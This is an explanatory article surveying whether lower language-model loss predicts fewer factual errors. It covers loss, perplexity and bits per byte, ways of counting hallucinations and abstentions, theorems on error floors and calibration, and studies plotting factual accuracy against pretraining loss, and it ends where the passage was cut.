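# Whether lower language modeling loss predicts fewer factual errors

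## Loss, perplexity and ways of counting factual errors

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the pieces that actually come next receive higher probabilities. The usual measure of how well it predicts text is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. A lower loss means better prediction, and computing it requires only text, with no human grader.

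People who use a model often care whether what it tells them is true. A factual error is a false statement about the world produced by a model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates such errors from failures of faithfulness, where the output conflicts with a document or instruction that the user supplied. Only factual errors matter here, and whether lower loss predicts fewer of them depends a good deal on which loss, which count of errors and which comparison a researcher uses.

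### From next-token prediction to a loss

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). To write text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

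Measuring loss involves no picking. The text already exists, and the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurs. For a text of N tokens and B bytes:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity = exp(loss)

Bits per byte = (N/B) × loss / ln 2

The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit (0.69 nats), and a token with probability 1/1024 has a loss of ten bits. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises whenever loss rises, so both give the same ranking of models as long as the text and the tokenizer stay the same.

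Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." with invented probabilities:

| Token | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 1/128 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cost in bits | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The losses on the seven tokens add up to 21 bits, or 3 bits per token. The average loss is therefore 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 nats per token, and the perplexity is 8. The sentence is 37 bytes long, counting spaces and the full stop, which gives 21/37 = 0.57 bits per byte. Only one of the 21 bits comes from the token that requires knowing the capital.

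### When two losses are comparable

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so two models' losses can be compared only on the same text. Evaluators also choose held-out text, which the models did not see in training, because a model that has memorised a passage scores well on it without predicting new ones any better. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a validation set of 18,523 documents that includes web pages, books, code and Wikipedia articles. Biderman and colleagues warn that the common practice of cutting long documents into non-overlapping windows favours models with longer context lengths.

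Loss per token and perplexity also depend on the tokenizer. Suppose that a second tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and that the model gives "Can" a probability of 1/2 and then "berra" a probability of practically 1. The sentence's total loss is still 21 bits, but it is now spread over eight tokens. Loss per token falls from 2.08 to 1.82 nats and perplexity from 8 to 6.2, although the model predicts the sentence exactly as well as before. For this reason, *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) states that perplexity "only makes sense in the context of a fixed tokenizer". Bits per byte stays at 0.57, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

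Bits per byte is the accepted way to compare models with different tokenizers, but it still depends on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so any difference in score comes from the tokenizer. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with equal vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. These differences arise because a tokenizer learns common strings from data, so even a uniform guess over its vocabulary favours ordinary text. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined trained models that shared one 24-layer design and one set of documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte on each benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score, at −0.30 in the strongest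 case. The benchmarks covered grammar, mathematics and programming, so this figure does not estimate the correlation for factual recall, but it is a reason to give more weight to comparisons in which the tokenizer stays fixed.

### Counting errors in short answers

Closed-book question answering is the most direct test. The model answers factual questions without documents or a search tool, and the evaluator compares each answer with a reference. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. A strict string match will reject a valid answer that is not on the list of accepted ones, so many evaluators now use a second language model as grader. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to 36 models and told them to answer only when confident. The grading model sorted the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and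 not attempted.

That last category is abstention: declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. Accuracy gives an abstention the same credit as a falsehood, which is none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this style of grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, since a guess sometimes turns out right. Accuracy thus mixes recall of facts with willingness to guess, and one cannot subtract it from 100% to get the share of false answers. When every attempted answer is either right or wrong, the correct relation is the one that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses in a proof:

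share wrong = share answered − share right

A model that answers many more questions and gets a few more right has higher accuracy but also makes more false statements. Two models in Jackson and colleagues' results differ in this way. The table gives approximate figures per 100 questions, with the numbers of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong as a share of all not right |
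|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |

Switching from Claude 4.1 Opus to GPT-5 would have given a user 3 more right answers and 18 more false ones per 100 questions. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how often they give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave aligned answers 38.8% of the time, but 30.0% of Llama's responses were hallucinations, compared with 58.7% of Gemma's. Llama abstained on most of the remaining questions.

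"Hallucination rate" has no single meaning, because studies divide the number of false answers by different totals. *KGHaluBench* divides by all responses. Other studies divide by attempted answers only, and this rate can improve a great deal when a model merely learns to abstain on questions it would get wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that after training that penalises false answers, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell slightly.

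Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining when it lacks the answer, and it can move in the opposite direction from the number of errors. For example, a model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 30/60, or 50%. A better-informed model with 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions makes fewer errors but has a higher rate of 20/30, or 67%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

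Sensible abstention depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often they are correct. When a calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time, for example if it assigns 30% to each of its answers and gets 30% of them right. A rule that withholds answers below 50% would stop this model from stating any of them.

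### Counting errors in longer texts, and without any writing

A biography of several paragraphs may contain forty correct details and ten false ones, and judging the whole text right or wrong would lose most of that information. Min and colleagues introduced the best-known alternative in *FActScore* (2023). It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen knowledge source. A text's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, so the biography above would score 0.8. A model's score is the average over the prompts it responds to.

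*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind FActScore: that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the contents of the source neither conflict nor overlap. A mistaken birthplace therefore lowers the score as much as a mistaken middle name, and a true statement that the source omits counts against the model. FActScore also measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by refusing prompts about obscure people.

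An evaluator can also test a model's factual knowledge without having it write anything. The evaluator changes a detail in a true sentence to make it false, then checks which version the model gives the higher probability, usually averaged per token. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in its FACTOR benchmark. The evaluator decides which facts to test, whereas a check of freely written text covers only the facts the model mentions, which tend to be the better-known ones. However, the test is further from actual use. A model that gives a true sentence a higher probability than a few prepared falsehoods might not produce the true one unprompted, and the test doesn't allow the model to abstain.

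### Loss on the correct answer

The gold-answer loss is a model's loss on the correct answer to a question, given the question. It is an intermediate measure between the loss on general text and a count of wrong answers. Biderman and colleagues describe how to compute it: join the question and answer, run the model once on the combined text, sum the log probabilities of only the answer's tokens, and reverse the sign. Some studies then divide it by the answer's length in tokens or bytes. The evaluator can also tell from the same run whether greedy decoding would have produced the answer, since that requires each of its tokens to be the most probable one at its position.

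Gold-answer loss is a more direct measure of factual recall than general loss, but it can still improve while the answer gets worse. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.2, with the rest spread thinly over other ways of starting a reply. A later version gives "Canberra" 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.5. The gold-answer loss has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but greedy decoding now produces "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

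In that example, the later version has mainly learned that the reply should begin with a city. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe the effect more generally by splitting the loss on a correct answer into three parts: format (replying with one of the available options at all), decision (choosing the right option), and rendering (wording it exactly as the reference does). Accuracy depends only on the decision part. They measured the parts in 49 released models with various tokenizers, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. In all sixteen combinations of benchmark, scoring style and model set, differences in format accounted for more of the variation in bits per byte than differences in decision did. This finding is about changing the tokenizer, and changing model size could affect the three parts differently.

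### Four meanings of "loss predicts errors"

Researchers who ask whether loss predicts factual errors may be making any of four comparisons.

One way to test whether lower loss predicts fewer factual errors is to compare models of different sizes, since larger models generally reach lower loss. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* that researchers commonly use validation loss as a stand-in for performance when models share the same training data. Another way is to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a single training run, to see whether errors decline as loss does.

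Models with equal loss need not make equally many factual errors. Suppose a second model gives "capital" in the example sentence a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/128, and "Canberra" 1/8 instead of 1/2, with "Sydney" now at 1/2. The sentence's total loss is still 21 bits and its perplexity is still 8, but greedy decoding now completes the sentence with the wrong city.

A strong correlation across model sizes does not show what happens at equal loss, because size may drive both quantities. In earlier work on tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of 0.989 between two measures of language modeling over models from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters. After they removed the average for each model size, the correlation was 0.057.

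In the remaining comparison, a model writes a sentence, and someone computes the perplexity of that sentence under the same model, hoping that a low value indicates truth. The other three comparisons rank models or checkpoints by their loss on reference text chosen in advance. The perplexity of a model's own output measures how probable the words are under that model, so how well it warns of errors depends on the model's calibration. For example, the second model above gives its false sentence about Sydney a perplexity of 6.6, lower than the 8 it gives to the true one.

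## What a loss value can and cannot guarantee about errors

If a reference text contains no falsehoods, a model that predicts it almost perfectly cannot state many falsehoods itself. A short calculation shows this, but in practice nobody can check whether a model predicts that well. Other theorems show that even a model that has learned its training text well must make errors on some kinds of fact at or above a minimum rate.

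### An upper limit from excess loss

Let p(x) be the probability that a statement drawn from the reference text is x, and q(x) the probability that the model writes x. The model's average loss on a whole statement, summed over its tokens, has two parts. One is the entropy of p, the unavoidable uncertainty of the text itself. The other is the excess loss, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

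KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the reference exactly.

Now suppose that p gives no probability to false statements, so that the sum runs over true ones only. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, which gives

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ ln Σ q(x)

The last sum is the probability that the model writes one of the statements found in the reference text. All of these are true, so the sum is at most 1 minus the share of the model's statements that are false. Hence

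share false ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p‖q))

The same limit holds for answers to questions if we average the excess loss over the questions. For 30-token statements, the limit works out as follows.

| Excess loss per token (nats) | Excess loss per statement (nats) | Largest possible share of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 0.105 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 95% |

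A model with an excess loss of only 0.05 nats per token can still produce false statements 78% of the time. For example, it might predict 29 tokens of each 30-token sentence as well as possible, with the remaining token being a year that the preceding words determine. If the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.22 and spreads the rest over wrong years, that token accounts for the sentence's entire excess loss of 1.5 nats, and 78% of the sentences sampled from the model are false. The excess loss alone therefore cannot guarantee a lower error rate.

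The limit depends on the excess loss, but evaluators can measure only the total loss, which also includes the entropy of the text. If the total is 2.00 nats per token, the excess is 0.05 if the entropy is 1.95, but 0.40 if the entropy is 1.60. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text nearly precisely enough to calculate the excess. Comparing two models on the same text cancels the entropy, but it gives only the difference between their excess losses, and the limit requires the excess loss of each model.

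Real text also contains falsehoods, and a model that matched it perfectly would repeat them at the same rate. Kalai and colleagues list false training text as one cause of error and cite studies in which models reproduced mistakes from their training data. Even a few falsehoods weaken the guarantee considerably. If 5% of the reference statements are false, the same kind of calculation shows that an excess of 0.105 nats per statement allows up to about 21% false statements, compared with 10% when all the reference statements are true.

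The limit is more practical for a question with one correct answer in one accepted wording. The entropy is then zero, so the excess loss equals the gold-answer loss summed over the answer's tokens. If this loss averages 0.5 nats over a set of questions, at most 39% of sampled answers are wrong. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce the right answer whenever the summed loss on a question is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because every token of that answer then has a probability above one half. The model that answered "Sydney" in the earlier example had a gold-answer loss of 0.92 nats, which is above this threshold.

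### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that lowering the loss cannot eliminate errors about arbitrary facts, those that no rule or pattern would let anyone infer. Its example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who has not read that sentence cannot tell it from the many similar sentences that are false. A model could, however, learn the rule that decides whether one number is larger than another.

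In their setting, the training set consists of n documents drawn independently from a fixed source. Each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and none contains a falsehood. The model then writes text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala also assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's arbitrary statements that are false then satisfies

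share false ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. It estimates the probability, which the developer cannot observe, that the next document from the source would state a fact absent from the training data. The estimate goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a fifth of the documents in a large sample contain a fact found in no other document there, about a fifth of new documents will contain a fact absent from the sample.

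A model is calibrated here if, for each probability z, the statements to which it gives probability z also have an average probability of z in the source. The miscalibration term adds up the departures from this rule and ranges from 0 to 1. The remaining two terms are usually small. One shrinks as the ratio of plausible falsehoods to facts grows, and the other covers chance variation in the sample.

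Suppose a million documents report people's lunches, 200,000 of the facts appear exactly once, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. Then at least about 19.3% (20% − 0.03% − 0.7%) of a perfectly calibrated model's statements about lunches must be false.

In the proof, about 20% of what the source states is absent from the training data, so a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. The model has no basis for choosing the true ones, and almost all unseen statements are false, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

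Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model whose share of false statements does not exceed the share of facts seen only once in training, so no substantially higher floor holds in general. The floor depends on the type of fact. They imagine that half of all posts about lunches might appear only once, whereas most published articles are cited or listed in several places. Their theorem therefore does not explain why models invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

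For a given training set, this floor does not change as the loss falls. A larger model may predict grammar, style and well-known facts better, but the number of facts that appear only once in the training set stays the same. More data may not lower the floor much either, because in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears once regardless of sample size.

The assumptions limit how directly the result applies to real systems, where documents contain many facts and some mistakes, and users supply prompts. Many facts are also partly predictable. For example, a model that has read that someone grew up in Lisbon can guess the person's native language, so the true floor for such facts may be lower. Researchers have since tested the relation on training data whose facts are fully known.

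Giving up calibration does not by itself remove the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, dropped the calibration assumption but still assumed that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They showed that if 10% of a model's output consists of statements absent from its training data, and at most one such statement in a million is true, then with 99% probability at least 9.999% of its output is false. In this setting, only a model that never goes beyond its training statements avoids errors altogether. The framework counts anything the source could produce as a fact, so this result too concerns statements that no reasoning could support.

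### Why low loss favours calibration

The miscalibration term could in principle cancel the floor, but training to lower the loss tends to keep that term small, because expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when predicted probabilities equal actual frequencies.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it answers correctly 60% of the time. If we count only whether each answer is right, its loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss by 0.023 nats, to 0.673, but the model still gives the same wrong answers.

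Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. A predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no sufficiently smooth adjustment of its output probabilities would lower its loss by much. A large neural network could make such an adjustment with a few more layers, so they expect extended training to have already found any that would help much. This expectation is plausible but unproven, and it does not hold for every kind of model. In one of their examples, logistic regression, a much simpler method, reaches the lowest loss available to it but is badly calibrated, even though always predicting 50% would have been perfectly calibrated.

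Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration directly in language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. On four datasets, base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with later instruction training were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. The experiment supports the premise of Kalai and Vempala's theorem but does not establish it, because the theorem needs calibration over everything a model might write, not just answers to questions.

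### Judging statements and generating them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived the once-seen result from a broader relation between writing and judging. Suppose a judge has to sort plausible strings into valid ones and errors. Half of the test strings come from the training source, which again contains no errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a string if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid strings, the theorem is

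share false ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is another measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training source that does.

The relation holds because twice the misjudgement rate equals the share of errors the judge accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model gives to those errors.
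- The share of valid text rejected equals, up to δ, the share of the model's output below the threshold. That output consists of errors, apart from some valid strings with a total probability of at most |V|/|E|.

Together, the two parts come to no more than the probability of all errors plus the two correction terms.

This version ties δ directly to the loss. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every string above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so a model trained to a minimum should have a δ close to zero.

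Applied to arbitrary facts, the relation gives a floor that covers prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid response. For N training examples, again with 99% probability,

share false ≥ once-seen share − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error share is now measured over all responses, including abstentions, and the once-seen share counts questions that appear exactly once with an answer. Suppose a model is asked for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and a once-seen share of 20%. After subtracting 0.5% for the number of possible wrong dates and 1.5% for chance, a calibrated model must give a false date in at least 18% of its responses. With one million examples, the minimum falls to about 8% because the allowance for chance is larger. The 2024 theorem would give no positive minimum here, because it subtracts 300/364, or 82%,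 for the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which is more than the once-seen share.

The relation also covers errors that a better model can avoid. Kalai and colleagues discuss trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot use a pronoun at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two. A model that uses longer contexts avoids this error and has a lower loss. Lower loss can therefore bring fewer errors where the training text contains a pattern to learn, although the floor for arbitrary facts remains.

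### Abstention, and how little loss it costs

A model can avoid the error floor by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no factual errors if the database is correct. Their theorem still applies, but the model's δ is large because it abstains far more often than the training source does. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala's earlier setting did not include abstention.

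The floor therefore does not apply to a model that developers have trained further to abstain when unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute the false answers such models still give mainly to grading that rewards guessing.

A language model can be changed to make few errors without raising its loss by much. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original. Less than 1% of its outputs are false. The probability of any document falls by a factor of at most 100, so the loss on a whole document rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token. The model is useless, but it shows that any general theorem that a low loss per token implies a substantial error rate must also assume something else, such as calibration.

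### When a model lacks room for the facts

Errors can remain even if the training data contain every fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a model that has to give each of a vast number of plausible statements a probability of being true. A small, random set of the statements are facts, and the rest are false. The model is trained on all of the facts, and its only limitation is memory.

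Guo and Li proved that such a model minimises its loss on these judgements by giving every fact the same high confidence, and giving exactly that confidence to a fraction of the falsehoods as well. Forgetting some facts, or becoming less sure of all of them, would be a worse use of its memory. With b bits of memory per fact, the fraction of falsehoods is 2⁻ᵇ, so each additional bit halves it. Ten bits per fact leave one falsehood in 1,024 indistinguishable from a fact. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, this would mean about 36 convincing wrong dates for every 100 people.

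No confidence threshold can then separate the two groups, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts these falsehoods. Guo and Li found a similar overlap in small networks that they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. In one of these networks, separating facts from falsehoods took about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for that network's loss.

The loss in this theorem is measured on true-or-false judgements, but a language model trains on next tokens, so the exact fractions do not apply to language models. The result still suggests why greater capacity could reduce errors on facts that a model has seen, without lowering the minimum error rate set by facts seen only once.

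### A wrong answer that hardly changes the loss

These results all concern error rates over many statements. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a low loss on one text shows that the model gets that text right. It uses an unambiguous task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and has to copy the string.

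Their proof covers transformers, the design behind most current language models, provided that the numbers marking each token's position stay within a bounded range. Most position schemes in use, including rotary embeddings, meet this condition, called compactness. Pasten and colleagues had shown that the output probabilities of such networks barely change when only a tiny fraction of the input changes and the last symbol stays the same.

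The argument then runs as follows.

1. Assume the model correctly copies a string α, however long it gets, and gives each correct bit a probability safely above one half.
2. Flip one bit of α to make a new string β. In a string of N bits, this changes only 1/N of the input.
3. If N is large enough, the model's probabilities for β are almost the same as for α. Greedy decoding therefore writes out α again, which is wrong at the flipped position.
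4. The loss on the correct copy of β is high at that position and low at all the others. Averaged over N bits, the single high value fades away as N grows.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the flipped position, where the probability is one in a million. The loss at the flipped bit is 13.8 nats, but the average is only 0.015 nats per bit, a perplexity of 1.015. For a model that copies α with complete certainty, the average loss on the wrongly copied string tends to zero.

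Veličković and colleagues tested a small transformer trained on copying and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, with strings of zeros that end in a one. As predicted, when the strings grew longer, the probability of the correct final bit collapsed while the loss on them approached the loss on strings of only zeros. This loss is for the string the model should have written, though they compute each bit's probability after the model's own earlier output. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its reply early.

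The theorem is about unfaithful copies, not factual errors, because copying a string from a prompt requires no knowledge of the world. It also shows only that at least one string of each sufficient length is copied wrongly, not how often a user would meet one. The averaging step also applies to facts. If a model assigns a probability of one in a million to the correct year of a treaty, that adds only 0.014 nats to its average loss over a 1,000-token article.

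### Accuracy, confidence and equal loss

Averaging over long texts is not the only difficulty. Veličković and colleagues also examined single yes-or-no questions, for a model that always answers with the same confidence. If c is the confidence and a the accuracy,

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61 nats, while one with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.93 nats. The second model makes a third fewer errors, but each of its errors has a loss of 4.6 nats, so someone choosing by loss would pick the first.

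Veličković and colleagues draw curves that connect all combinations of accuracy and confidence with the same loss. For a loss of 0.61, their formula gives these values:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed to keep the loss at 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 87% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

A more accurate model has a higher loss if it falls short of the required accuracy. A model that is too cautious can also have a higher loss despite making fewer errors. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of only 0.60 has a loss of 0.55. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.85 makes twice as many errors but has a lower loss, 0.51.

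Poor calibration causes both reversals. If confidence matched accuracy in each case, the loss would be 0.61 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 0.50 at 0.80, so the more accurate model would have the lower loss. But real models are more confident on some questions than on others, and then even perfect calibration does not ensure this order. Suppose one model is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time. A second model is certain and right on 48% of the questions, and on the rest it is 50% sure and right half the time. The second model is right only 74% of the time overall, but its loss is 0.36, compared with 0.56 for the first. If both have to answer everything, the second model makes slightly more errors despite its lower loss. If both may abstain when less than 80% sure, the second answers 48% of the questions with no errors, while the first answers none. A lower loss can therefore reflect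 a better separation of known from unknown answers, which reduces errors only if the model is allowed to abstain.

To see how often loss and accuracy disagree in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps over 5,000 steps. On new strings of at most 16 bits, the maximum length in training, checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. The task has a simple rule and requires no memory of facts, so these correlations can't be used as estimates for factual recall. They do show that loss and accuracy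 can agree on text like the training data and disagree elsewhere, which matters when people ask a model about subjects that the text used to measure its loss hardly covers.

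## Studies that plot factual accuracy against pretraining loss

Lower loss often goes with higher accuracy in a family of models trained on the same text, and the correlation can be very strong for questions of fact. The correlation is weaker when the models are trained on different text, and it is of little help for ranking models whose losses are nearly equal.

### One curve for models of different sizes

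In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and ran 12 tests on each checkpoint.

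Two of the tests measure closed-book question answering. TriviaQA has 11,313 English trivia questions, and the other test has 10,613 Chinese questions based on NLPCC-KBQA. The prompt shows the model a few questions with their answers, and the model's answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one. Base models prompted this way rarely abstain, so the share of wrong answers is roughly 100% minus the accuracy.

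The study uses training loss rather than loss on held-out text. This probably makes little difference, because 93.4% of the documents appeared only once in training, so the models were mostly predicting text that was new to them.

The table gives the correlation between loss and score for five of the tests. The Spearman correlation is −1 if a checkpoint with lower loss always has a higher score, and the Pearson correlation is −1 if the points lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

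| Test | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| MMLU (English exam questions) | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | −0.975 | −0.874 |

On both closed-book sets, accuracy rose smoothly from the beginning as the loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two sets of word problems (English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. To check whether this threshold came from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and by squared error over all the options. Neither score beat guessing until the loss had fallen below the threshold.

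Any quantity that changes steadily during training, such as the number of tokens processed, would correlate strongly with accuracy, so a correlation of −0.996 is less impressive than it looks. Better evidence for loss is that the checkpoints of all three model sizes lie on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.00, two models of different sizes have indistinguishable TriviaQA results. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against training compute instead, the three sizes formed separate curves on most tests. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and the finished models largely fell on common curves too.

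Du and colleagues found the same pattern in models they did not train. They read losses and scores off the published graphs for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For each of six tests of question answering and common sense, most points again lay on one curve. But early in training, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of smoothing in the published graphs.

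Du and colleagues point out that it is not obvious why loss averaged over all tokens should predict accuracy on particular questions. One plausible explanation is that models trained on the same mixture of text improve on its different parts in similar proportions. Average loss would then reflect progress on facts as well as on grammar and style. If so, the relation between loss and accuracy should hold as long as the mixture stays the same.

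### Repeated and paraphrased text

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested the relation under larger changes to the training procedure. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens from one corpus, Dolma-3. Some models trained on each document once, while others trained on the same documents many times. A third group also trained on paraphrases, which a small language model produced by rewriting documents as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or mathematical text.

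Qin and colleagues then plotted test results against bits per byte on held-out documents from the same corpus. For every test, runs of all sizes and training strategies fell on a single curve. This is a stricter check than varying only size and training length, because training on question-and-answer paraphrases could have improved results on question-answering tests without an equal improvement in general loss.

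TriviaQA was one of the tests, but the result is a gold-answer loss in bits per byte. Models this small answer almost no trivia questions correctly, so a plot of their accuracy would show very little, while their gold-answer loss still varies. If one model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 1 in 100, the gold-answer loss is much lower for the second model (4.6 nats, compared with 9.2), but an answer sampled from either model is still wrong at least 99% of the time. Greedy decoding could also be wrong for both.

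The Bridging study therefore shows that general loss predicts how much probability small models give to correct trivia answers. It does not show how many false answers they give, or whether two models with the same gold-answer loss give equally many. Part of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer a question requires, as in the Canberra example. Du and colleagues object similarly to scoring multiple-choice tests by the perplexity of the correct option. They cite Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, who found that the perplexity of correct and incorrect options fell together for most of training and separated only near the end.

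Du and colleagues measured accuracy on facts with a fixed data strategy. Qin and colleagues varied the data strategy but measured only the probability of correct answers. Each study used only one source of text.

### How often scores follow a simple curve

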